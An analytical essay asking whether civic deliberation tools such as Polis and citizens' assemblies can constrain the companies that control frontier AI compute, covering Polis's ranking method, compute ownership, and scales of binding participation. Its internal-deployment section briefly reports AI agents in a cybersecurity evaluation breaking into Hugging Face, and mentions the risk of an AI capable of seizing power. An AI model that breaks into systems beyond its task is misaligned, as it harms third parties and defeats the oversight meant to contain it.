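# Whether civic deliberation tools can constrain whoever controls frontier compute

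## What deliberation tools do and who controls frontier compute

Civic deliberation tools are methods and software that let many people share their views on a public question, weigh reasons and find where they agree. They include online platforms such as Polis, citizens' assemblies, and discussions in which an AI system summarises or translates what people write. Governments, political movements and campaign groups have used them on questions from ride-hailing to climate policy, and some advocates now propose using them to govern artificial intelligence. The most capable AI models depend on frontier compute, the clusters of specialised chips large enough to train and run them, and a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. People disagree about whether the tools can constrain those companies, or a state in the same position. Critics argue that a public process can make a decision legitimate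 without making anybody obey it.

### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source web application from 2012. A convener, such as a ministry, a city or a company, starts a conversation by describing the topic, usually supplies some opening statements, and decides whether moderators must approve new ones. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can add their own, in up to 140 characters, for others to vote on. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a conversation on whether cats or dogs make the better pet. A participant might vote on the claim that dogs are more loyal, then add that people undervalue rabbits.

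Few participants vote on every statement, so the order in which statements appear matters. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed the software, explain in *Polis* that it draws the next statement at random but with unequal odds. A statement's odds rise when many of its voters agreed with it, when few passed, and when votes on it help distinguish one kind of participant from another. New statements also get a boost from a factor that starts at 9, drops to 2 after fifteen votes and then approaches 1. Polis multiplies these factors and squares the result.

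The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, then compresses the table into two dimensions that keep as much of the variation in votes as possible. The result is a map that places people who voted alike close together. Without using age, party or income, a clustering algorithm tries sorting participants into two, three, four and five groups, and Polis keeps the number that best separates the groups.

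Polis can then rank statements by "group-aware consensus". For each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(1 + agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they have little effect once many people have. The statement's score is the product of the groups' estimates.

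In a hypothetical consultation on chatbots in schools, 100 people have voted on every statement, and Polis has put 70 of them in group A and 30 in group B.

| Statement | A: agree (of 70) | B: agree (of 30) | Total agree | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils may use chatbots for homework | 68 | 3 | 71 | 0.958 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| Schools must tell parents which chatbots pupils use | 42 | 23 | 65 | 0.597 | 0.750 | 0.448 |
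| Schools should ban chatbots | 3 | 27 | 30 | 0.056 | 0.875 | 0.049 |

A plain count would put the homework statement first, by 71 votes to 65. Polis ranks the statement about telling parents far above it, because one low estimate lowers the whole product. Group size barely affects the calculation, so the group of 30 counts about as much as the group of 70. Small and colleagues intend this to protect against a tyranny of the majority.

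The drawback is that the ranking depends on how the software groups participants. Suppose it had split group A over telling parents, with the 42 supporters in one group and the 28 opponents in another. The statement's score would fall from 0.448 to about 0.02, well below the homework statement at about 0.11, even though nobody had changed a vote. Real conversations rarely divide so neatly, but Gelauff, who examined 119 of them with at least 100 participants each, gives reasons to treat the groups with caution. Polis never reports fewer than two groups or more than five. Each round of calculation also starts from the previous one, so an outsider cannot reproduce the final grouping from the votes alone.

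Participants in those conversations could see fewer than half of the submitted statements. Conveners chose the opening statements, set the rules for rejecting new ones and decided who heard about the exercise. Gelauff therefore advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes and to say openly what they were looking for.

Even when a deliberation tool works perfectly, it produces only information. Small and colleagues describe the output as a map of opinion for other processes to use, and the convener decides what happens next.

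### Assemblies and AI-mediated discussion

Polis gives its users little room to argue, since they vote on one another's statements without replying to them. There is much more room in a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to resemble the population, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. But assemblies are small, typically with between 50 and 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on what AI could add to democratic discussion. Some conveners combine the two methods. Austria's national climate assembly of 2022 met over six weekends while five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants in all, gave it input.

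Enríquez and colleagues think that language models can ease the trade-off between the depth of deliberation and the number of participants. A model can summarise thousands of contributions, translate between participants, point out areas of agreement and help people put their views into words. Each extra participant then requires some computing time instead of a facilitator's hours. They also warn that models tend to flatter their users, lean towards Western cultural values and under-represent minority opinions in summaries. For reasons like these, they would avoid involving models closely in formal decisions.

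The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also lists the risk that the infrastructure for deliberation will concentrate in private hands. A public discussion about a leading AI company could easily run on that company's model, on hardware that the company or its suppliers control.

### The Plurality programme

*Plurality* (2024) makes the broadest political case for these tools. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wrote it with help from a community of volunteers. Taiwan's government has used Polis in making policy. The book calls for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. It contrasts this approach with techno-libertarianism, which would leave technology to private owners and markets with as little public control as possible, and with centralised AI governance, which would put a single authority in charge of steering it.

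One technical objection to leaving things to the market comes from Buterin (2024), who argues in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* that modern information technology lets its maker keep exercising power over the people who use it. Individual choice at the point of purchase therefore protects users less than a libertarian might hope. Tang objected to relying on a central authority, telling the AI Now Institute that no ministry could monitor millions of AI agents and that a system with one overseer is brittle because it has no second line of defence.

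Weyl and Tang would instead build "bridging" systems, among other things. The book's chapter *Augmented Deliberation* describes these as systems that aim to connect people across their divisions, whereas social media feeds tend to show people more of what they and others like them already enjoy. The largest attempt so far is Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches users' corrections to posts. The group-aware ranking in Polis works on the same principle.

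In the AI Now Institute interview, Tang calls the fair distribution of compute a necessary condition for democratising AI, but warns that a country that runs somebody else's models on its own servers has only "distributed the terminals" of a central power. Tang wants a "plural sector" of cooperatives, mission-bound companies, advocacy groups and spiritual organisations to audit AI systems and probe them for faults. Tang also suggests that countries measure the harm a foreign model does and keep it out of schools and workplaces until the harm stops. This last proposal attaches a consequence to a public judgement, but it works only if a government is willing to shut the model out and the developer needs that country's market enough to care.

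### Who controls frontier compute

Control of AI chips is split between the companies that own them and those that rent them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, rent nearly all the hardware they use.

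Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
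| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

The ranges are wide, and for Google and Meta they reflect uncertainty about how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier models, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's share is rising because both have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

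Control can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic has closer ties to Amazon. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper, in convertible notes and nonvoting stock, while Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon's stock gives it no vote, but it supplies much of the compute Anthropic depends on. Both companies are compute holders for this report's purposes, because Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic decides what to train on them.

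Compute is even more concentrated among states. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. These shares describe where clusters are located and exclude clusters unknown to outsiders. A cluster in Texas falls under American law, but its owner still runs it. The panel also reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. These companies therefore often decide on safeguards, access and release.

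Governments have some power over them. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, notes that China's internet regulator reviews models before the public can use them, and that the United States has a voluntary scheme for early government access to certain models. The chips depend on a few suppliers. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. The United Nations panel reports that one company has at least 80% of the world market in each of several such steps.

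### What it costs

Most institutions cannot afford frontier compute. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and OpenAI alone plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The most detailed account of one developer's obligations comes from Anthropic's share-offering documents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported in November that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, though revenue has been growing fast.

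Not all of that money is due soon, or certain to be spent. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, according to 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some $213.8 billion carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as partners' financing, finished buildings and regulators' approval.

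A company with commitments on this scale needs its clusters to earn money, so a public request to delay a model or leave capacity idle is also a request to give up revenue. Citizens could not easily build a rival either. Stanger proposes a federation of AI systems run by libraries and other civic bodies, and estimates its full cost at $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. That is about 2% a year of the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expect to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The federation would give communities their own systems, but it would not change who controls the frontier clusters.

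In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) raises the same difficulty about Meta's promise to put a powerful AI agent in everyone's hands, since the companies would still decide how to allocate the compute behind it. A deliberation tool faces a harder version of the problem because it distributes neither chips nor models. If a careful process, with representative participants and strong support in every opinion group, concluded that a developer should postpone its next large training run, the developer would still have the chips, the contracts and a reason to carry on. It is unclear what would make it stop.

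## The argument that deliberation gives legitimacy without leverage

The critics' argument depends on the difference between legitimacy and leverage. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a decision came from a rightful procedure. Leverage is the ability to make another actor worse off for ignoring a demand than for meeting it. A court order usually has both. The losing side may accept that the trial was fair, and if it refuses to pay, the court can seize its property.

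Legitimacy and leverage can exist without each other. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of the most widely accepted documents, but the political theorist Landemore concedes in the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that no court can enforce it and that plenty of its signatories violate it daily. Leverage without legitimacy is also common. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private companies that set rules on speech, visibility and access for huge numbers of people, outside the institutions that the public recognises as having authority. Similarly, Amazon could probably do great damage to Anthropic by withholding chips, if their contracts allow it, although no public procedure gave Amazon that power.

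Philosophers also use "legitimate" in a normative sense, for power that people ought to accept whether or not they do. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) use the word this way when they ask what would give AI developers the right to govern other people's lives.

### Four premises

No single critic sets out the whole argument, but together they supply its steps:

1. A process constrains an actor only if ignoring the result would cost that actor more than complying.
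2. Tools that find agreement do not change those costs.
3. Compute holders do not depend on the participants' cooperation, so the participants have nothing to withdraw.
4. A compute holder that runs the process itself keeps control of the agenda and a veto over the result.

If the first three premises hold, a compute holder can ignore any result that goes against its interests, no matter how representative the participants are or how strongly they agree. The fourth premise rules out an obvious solution, which is for the company to organise the process itself and promise to listen.

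The sociologist Erik Olin Wright and the political scientist Archon Fung come closest to the first premise in *Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance*, where they warn that when participants are weak, the rules tend to reduce their role to advice that the powerful can heed or ignore. Maas and Moreno Inglés supply most of the third premise by treating computing power as the main productive asset of AI companies. They also hold the fourth premise, as do Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, and the Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own deliberative process.

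Even Audrey Tang accepts much of the second premise. In *Who Controls AI?*, a September interview, Tang (2026) said that tools "change nothing" without a response path, meaning someone in authority who has agreed beforehand to respond to the result.

### The cost of ignoring a result

An inequality makes the first premise more precise. It is a reconstruction, and none of these critics uses it. An actor complies with a result when

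C < pS + R

C is what the actor would lose by complying with the result, p is the probability of a sanction for ignoring it, and S is the size of that sanction. R is whatever else the actor would lose by ignoring the result, such as reputation, customers or its staff's cooperation.

Suppose a citizens' assembly asks a developer to delay a model by three months, which would cost the developer $2 billion. These figures are invented.

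| Demand and circumstances | C | pS | R | pS + R | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, after a little-known consultation | 2,000 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Ignore |
| Delay, after a widely respected assembly | 2,000 | 0 | 300 | 300 | Ignore |
| Publish safety tests, after the same assembly | 200 | 0 | 300 | 300 | Comply |
| Delay, with a 50% chance of a 4,000 fine | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,300 | Comply |

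The penalty for refusing, R, is six times as large for the respected assembly as for the little-known consultation, and the developer still refuses to delay. But the same assembly does get the developer to publish the safety tests, without any law requiring it. The second premise is therefore too strong, because a good process can raise R by making refusal look worse. The critics can defend the narrower claim that the increase is too small to matter when a demand is expensive to meet, as a demand to leave frontier compute idle would be.

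In the example, a fine of 4,000 makes the developer comply only if it thinks the chance of paying is above 42.5%. A fine below 1,700 would not make it comply even if punishment were certain.

Competition also raises C. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare voluntary participation to voluntary ethics codes, which leave each company better off staying out even though all would gain if everyone joined. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 is business lost to rivals. A rule that delayed every developer would cut C to 1,200, and a 22.5% chance of the same fine would then be enough. A deliberative process aimed at one company would not reduce C.

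### Persuasion and public charters

The inequality leaves out persuasion. A company might comply without being forced because the participants convinced it. This possibility is central to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of deliberation, in which the "unforced force of the better argument" prevails over coercion and bargaining power. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a long line of critics of this view, who observe that real deliberation inherits society's inequalities of power, status and information, and so favours some speakers over others.

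Deliberation influences the people who take part, and these usually don't include the executives who decide on training runs at companies that control frontier compute. Even if every participant agreed, the company would only receive a report of their view. That report could still persuade the executives, especially if it raised facts or objections they had missed. It is least likely to do so when they already understand the objection and accepting it could cost the company billions of dollars.

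Landemore replies differently to the second premise, by arguing that a text without legal force can help people who have power to act together. She proposes a global constitution for AI, written in three stages. A consultation run through the chatbots of the largest AI companies would produce a first draft within months. People would then test and correct it through online deliberation. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global citizens' assembly would make the final decision. The charter would be binding only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. Governments could invoke it, campaigners could cite it, and those who flouted it would damage their reputations.

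Landemore also names tougher consequences for those who refuse to take part. They might lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable arrangements for compute or chips. Each loss would raise R. A charter could make these losses more likely by defining what a scattered coalition should defend and what counts as breaking the rules.

But the leverage would come from the coalition, and its threats would be weaker against those who already have plenty of compute. Exclusion from a compute-sharing arrangement hurts a country that is short of compute. It does much less to the United States, which has far more compute than any other country, or to a company that already owns its chips. A threat to cut off the supply of new chips would be more serious, but the few countries and companies that make them would have to join in.

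Timing is another problem. Landemore expects the charter to gain weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration did, but she wants a quick first draft because there may not be even a few years to act. Until the slower stages follow, the public would depend on a text that AI companies had helped produce with their own models. She acknowledges that such a text would have limited legitimacy, and wants the United Nations to keep the companies from owning the process. She argues that some leverage is better than none, and she is probably right if the alternative is having no common text at all.

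### Whether compute holders need anyone's cooperation

The third premise rests on an idea that Maas and Moreno Inglés take from Marx, that those who own the means of production decide how others may use them. They note that it is hard to define the means of production in AI, since data, undersea cables and processors are all productive assets, but they follow several earlier studies in putting massive computing power first. If they are right, members of the public who deliberate about a model are discussing how to use something that others own.

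An AI developer that owns its compute still needs customers, staff, electricity, investors and permits. The premise is more convincing if it covers only the leverage people have as participants in a deliberation. A person who votes on Polis statements contributes an opinion, and the company loses nothing if that person stops. The same person might have leverage as an engineer at the company, a large customer or a resident whose council must approve a data centre, but a deliberation tool does not automatically connect that leverage to the opinions they contribute.

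Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that companies also need legitimacy, which participants are well placed to give. A credible public process can settle controversial questions about a model's behaviour and let a company proceed when its stakeholders disagree. For several critical kinds of decision, they expect such a process to cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up under antitrust law or losing market value as public trust declines.

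This is a good reason for a company to hold a public process, and perhaps to adopt results that cost it little, but a weaker reason to adopt expensive ones. Ovadya and colleagues argue for the saving but do not measure it, and two of their three alternatives are government actions. A company that thinks regulation and antitrust action unlikely can therefore expect to lose most of the saving. It may still find consultation worthwhile as publicity, whatever it does with the results. Ovadya and colleagues call democratic AI necessary but insufficient for a good outcome.

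In the September interview, Tang attacks the third premise more directly, calling it a misconception that control lies where the model is. Tang argues that a system, whatever its origin, is governed by whoever sets the evaluation, decides what the system is rewarded for and determines how people can appeal. Every consequential deployment also needs a human institution to sign off, and Tang says "that signature is where power sits". For example, a model does nothing in a hospital until the hospital adopts it. On this view, compute holders depend on thousands of institutions, many of which the public can influence.

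Tang suggests four safeguards for anyone who signs:

- a second supplier that can take over the work
- an audit trail that outsiders can read
- a contractual right to leave
- a rehearsed plan for running a less capable system

These safeguards make it easier for the buyer to leave, which makes a threat to leave more believable to the developer. In the inequality, they raise R. A single hospital would barely affect a frontier developer's revenue, but a national health service or a large group of buyers might. The safeguards also depend on there being a second supplier that would behave differently.

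### Models that no outsider has approved

Tang's reply does not work as well for models that a developer uses itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system does valuable work but has no outside customer, and the compute holder itself signs off on its use.

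This kind of use is common and significant. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack capabilities that was available within the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Kwon and Casper add that internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Some will comply with any request, and some can change experimental code or launch training runs. Companies also use these versions to build their next models, so decisions that no outsider sees affect which models hospitals and ministries can later choose from.

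Outsiders cannot easily deliberate about a system they have never heard of. Released models generate user reports, research and press coverage, but Kwon and Casper find that internal models generate no such signals unless the company discloses something. Employees are the main exception. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at both companies thought unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Harm can also occur before a company sells a model to anyone, as it did in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

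Internal use is already partly regulated. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California, New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers all require plans for managing its risks and reports on the risks that remain. But these duties do not require a company to get anyone else's permission. Kwon and Casper point out that the Californian and New York laws do not define how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before certain duties apply, and provide no independent way to verify what it reports. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), some companies reported finishing external safety tests before broad internal use and others only afterwards. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

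Focusing on release could even make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a wide gap between internal and public models would leave society less able to understand and react to what AI can do. It also argues that intervening at the public release of an AI capable of seizing power would probably be too late. If an assembly persuaded a developer to hold back a model for six months, the developer could comply and spend those months using the model for its own research.

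Tang is therefore right about many decisions, including most uses of AI by public services. But the argument does not apply to decisions about training a model or using it inside the laboratory, and owning or renting the compute matters most for those decisions.

### Who sets the questions

The fourth premise applies to the public consultations that developers have run themselves. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech in which Chwalisz welcomed these experiments but listed their limits. She said that the companies set the agenda and often leave key questions off it, that public input remains advisory, and that the methods have fallen short of established democratic standards, for example by filtering out people who know little about AI. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever amount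 to oversight, or is only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. The Odyssean Institute similarly calls participation without structural authority a "symbolic gesture".

Maas and Moreno Inglés note that organisers rarely let participants say that nobody should build the system at all. A consultation on how a chatbot should discuss politics may be open and well run without letting participants question whether the company should train the chatbot. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which reviews eight participatory projects, adds that organisations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda and ownership.

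Maas and Moreno Inglés have a deeper objection, which would apply even if a company followed every recommendation. They use the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which a person is dominated when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. The subjects of a kind dictator live well but have no guarantee that this will last. People whom a developer may choose to consult or exclude are in the same position, to a lesser degree. The inequality cannot capture this objection because it only predicts whether a company will comply in a particular case, and a company that complies a hundred times because it has little to lose has not given up any power.

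Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to provide what they call "participation teeth". An independent person trained in choosing and including stakeholders would have a legal right to join the design process. Developers would have to publish the advice they received and show what they did with it, and participants could contest the result. The European Union's AI Act falls well short of this, because it refers to involving stakeholders "when relevant" or "where appropriate" and lets companies decide when that is. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection that all this would be costly, but think it worthwhile.

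The fourth premise describes what companies usually do, but a developer could instead give up its veto in advance and let an independent body choose the question. Ovadya and colleagues recommend moving in that direction for some decisions. The critics would then ask what happens when the developer wants its veto back.

### Countervailing power

Fung and Wright studied this problem long before the current AI companies existed. They supported "empowered participatory governance", in which ordinary citizens work with officials on practical problems such as running schools or policing a neighbourhood. They conceded to critics that such schemes generally need "countervailing power", meaning any mechanism that reduces or neutralises the advantages of the ordinarily powerful. One example is a parents' organisation that can stand up to school administrators.

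| | Little countervailing power | Substantial countervailing power |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions from the top | Powerful interests capture the agency | Organised groups fight over decisions |
| Participation and collaboration | Co-option and window dressing | Empowered participatory governance |

The bottom row matters most here because it describes the same kind of participation with very different results. Where ordinary people have no organisation supporting them, entrenched interests write the rules. They can limit the topics, choose the participants and make the outcome advisory, which is close to what Chwalisz found in AI companies. Even fair rules do not solve the problem, since professionals and companies have more time, knowledge and money.

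One of Fung and Wright's cases comes from Quincy, a logging town in California. About twenty environmentalists, timber businessmen and local officials met in the library to end a bitter dispute, and later produced a plan for about 2.5 million acres of forest. National environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, fought it. They worried more about towns without capable environmentalists than about Quincy, which had its own. The Sierra Club's president said that industry expected better odds in local forums and wanted to escape tough national rules. Congress adopted the plan in 1998, but one success in a well-organised town could not show what would happen elsewhere.

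The same worry applies to AI if governments or companies offer deliberation as a substitute for regulation. A citizens' assembly is also weaker than the Quincy group because its members are strangers chosen by lot, who usually go home when it ends. Another organisation then has to take up their recommendations and put pressure on a company that ignores them.

The designers of a process can't easily create that organisation either. Fung and Wright argue that countervailing power usually comes from outside, through social movements and interest groups, and that groups skilled in lawsuits and campaigns often struggle with collaboration. Others are more hopeful about what institutions can do. In *Contested Terrain*, Fox (2020) looks for ways international development projects can help countervailing power grow, on the premise that even a partial opening from above may give people room to organise.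 *Policy-making as Power-building* argues that governments should deliberately build such power by bringing more groups into policymaking. On either view, a consultation that connects participants with unions, campaigners or one another would do more to build countervailing power than one that only collects their answers.

### Consultation as protection for the powerful

Some critics go further and argue that consultation helps the powerful by making a disputed decision look like an agreed one. If so, it would lower pS + R in the inequality, since a regulator might go easier on a company that had consulted the public, and customers might object less. Fung and Wright cite a precedent from American employment law. The legal scholar Susan Bisom-Rapp argued that courts shielded employers from liability for harassment and discrimination if the employers set up a grievance procedure and offered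 diversity training. Fung and Wright thought these two steps alone did little about subtler forms of discrimination.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, make the charge against public agencies that use AI. They analysed 22 documents on a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, facial recognition in Detroit and a police surveillance ordinance in Oakland. They argue that agencies recognise participation only in forms they can record, such as attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance reports. Demands not to deploy a system at all do not fit these forms, so they go unrecorded. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted the community, and the record "legitimates harm as consent".

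The way Polis ranks statements can have a similar effect. In the hypothetical consultation on chatbots in schools, 27 of the 30 people in the smaller group wanted a ban, but the ban came last because the larger group opposed it. A convener who published only the top-ranked statements would leave out the smaller group's support for a ban.

Pandey and Saxena do not think legal force alone would solve this, because an agency required by law to consult people still has to document that it did so. Oakland's ordinance was among the strongest in the United States, but its organisers immediately saw that its exception for "exigent circumstances" could be used to get around it. The only arrangement Pandey and Saxena describe as having made participation meaningful is UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project on workplace technology in which a trade union independent of the employer backed a legal agreement.

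Their evidence shows how a record can filter out dissent, but not how often it does. They chose the three cases, all involving American public agencies, to illustrate different versions of the problem. They also treat Oakland's partial success as a sign that the trap had moved elsewhere, which makes it hard to say what would count against the theory.

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) describe "decoys" that create an illusion of accountability while the AI industry gathers money, infrastructure and political influence. Public consultation is not one of their five decoys, but they complain that debates about whether models are inclusive or biased draw attention away from ownership and finance. A consultation on a chatbot's values could easily do the same. But they also say that even hostile critics can end up strengthening the industry, so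 it is unclear what kind of criticism would not.

A narrower version of the charge would be easier to test, namely that regulators, courts and large customers treat AI companies more leniently after a public consultation. If they do, a company can refuse the public's demands more easily after an advisory process than if it had never asked.

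## Degrees of binding force and the companies' own consultations

How easily a company can refuse the public's demands depends partly on what it agreed to before the consultation. It may have promised only to listen, to adopt the result unless it has certain reasons not to, or to adopt the result without a veto. Ovadya and colleagues arrange these possibilities on a scale of six "Democracy Levels", presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. The scale measures how much of a decision a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company or a regulator, has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes from the scale for self-driving cars, which measures how much of the driving a person has handed to the software.

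### The six levels

The paper's example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people. A company at each level would make those rules differently.

| Level | How the company makes its rules on persuasion | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | It writes the rules itself | Anything |
| L1 | It asks an assembly for recommendations, then writes the rules | Ignore or reinterpret the recommendations |
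| L2 | An assembly writes the rules, which take effect by default | Amend or veto them, but only by a procedure or on grounds fixed in advance |
| L3 | An assembly writes the rules, and the company has no veto | Show that a rule is infeasible, by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L4 | A binding assembly starts automatically, for example whenever the company is about to deploy a new model | Show that a rule is infeasible, but not avoid holding the assembly |
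| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work | Take part in a system of checks and balances that it does not control |

An L1 recommendation has no effect until somebody at the company acts on it, whereas an L2 rule applies until somebody gives a reason to stop it. L4 partly addresses the complaint that companies control the agenda, because the company can no longer skip a question when the answer might be awkward.

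The company still decides which questions the process covers. Ovadya and colleagues apply the levels to one area of decisions at a time, and they allow a binding process to expire, for example after two years or once a model passes a certain test. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise an L4 process for its chatbot's behavior while making every decision about training runs at L0.

A level also describes only what the company has agreed to. In the inequality C < pS + R, a public promise to adopt the result raises R, because breaking a promise looks worse than ignoring advice. The promise raises pS only if somebody can enforce it. Ovadya and colleagues ask separately whether the authority has said it will bind itself and whether it is legally and technically able to.

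### Power and quality

A powerful process can still be a bad one, so Ovadya and colleagues assess a process on thirteen further points, in three groups. Process quality includes whether the participants are representative and well informed, and whether anybody could manipulate the result. Delegation covers the authority's ability and commitment to follow through. Trust covers whether the public knows about the process and accepts it, and whether outside watchdogs monitor it.

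Meta has examples of both mismatches. It treats its Oversight Board's rulings on appeals about individual posts as binding, so Ovadya and colleagues place these decisions at L4. But the board was not designed to represent users. The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, describes its members as elite lawyers, former policymakers and people from large civil society organisations. Meta's Community Forums try to recruit a representative group but only inform the company's decisions, which puts them at L1. The Oversight Board's advice on general policy is also at L1, so Meta keeps the final say over its rules.

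Ovadya and colleagues warn against raising a process to a level it is not good enough for, since the authority would then have to carry out a badly made decision. As an example of a tool with known weaknesses, they give the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system in which language models draft statements that a group of people might all accept. It gives participants no information about the subject, and they could skew the result by misrepresenting their opinions.

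Ovadya and colleagues do not want every decision at L5. They see less reason to transfer power over emergencies and private technical matters, and more reason when a decision imposes large burdens on outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out. One of their examples is the choice of safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. That choice bears much more directly on frontier compute than anything the companies have so far put to the public.

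### Arnstein's ladder

Ovadya and colleagues also drew on *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranked eight kinds of participation in American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, a federal programme on which Arnstein had advised the government. The last column below gives an approximate match with the Democracy Levels.

| Rung | What citizens get | Nearest level |
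|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on committees that exist to win their support | L0 |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | L0 |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no channel for a reply | L0 |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that it will matter | L1 |
| 5. Placation | An advisory role, while officials judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible | L1 |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | No close match |
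| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the seats, or a veto | L3 or L4 |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | L5 |

Arnstein's scale makes finer distinctions among weak forms of participation, while the Democracy Levels make finer distinctions among strong ones. A rigged advisory committee and an honest consultation could both count as L1, and only the separate assessment of quality would distinguish them. Arnstein would have been suspicious of L3's exception for infeasible rules, because an L3 process can turn into placation if the company itself judges what is feasible.

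The schemes differ most in how they expect power to change hands. The Democracy Levels are largely a guide for an authority considering whether to give up some of its power, and they come with a questionnaire on the benefits of doing so. Arnstein thought that people with power normally want to keep it, and that when it was shared it had usually been "taken by the citizens, not given by the city". Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities had shared power with residents to any significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the city to do so.

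Philadelphia, one of the fifteen, wrote an application of more than 400 pages without consulting residents and then asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened to organise a protest, won two weeks to review the application and replaced its section on participation with their own. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for community organisers and planners who answered to it. City planners could not send a plan to the council until they had settled any differences with the residents, although the council kept a final veto under federal law.

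The residents had leverage because Philadelphia wanted a federal grant and they could endanger it. They also had an organisation before the negotiations began, and Arnstein thought a partnership needed one to work well. People recruited by a polling company to advise an AI developer have neither advantage.

### Collective Constitutional AI

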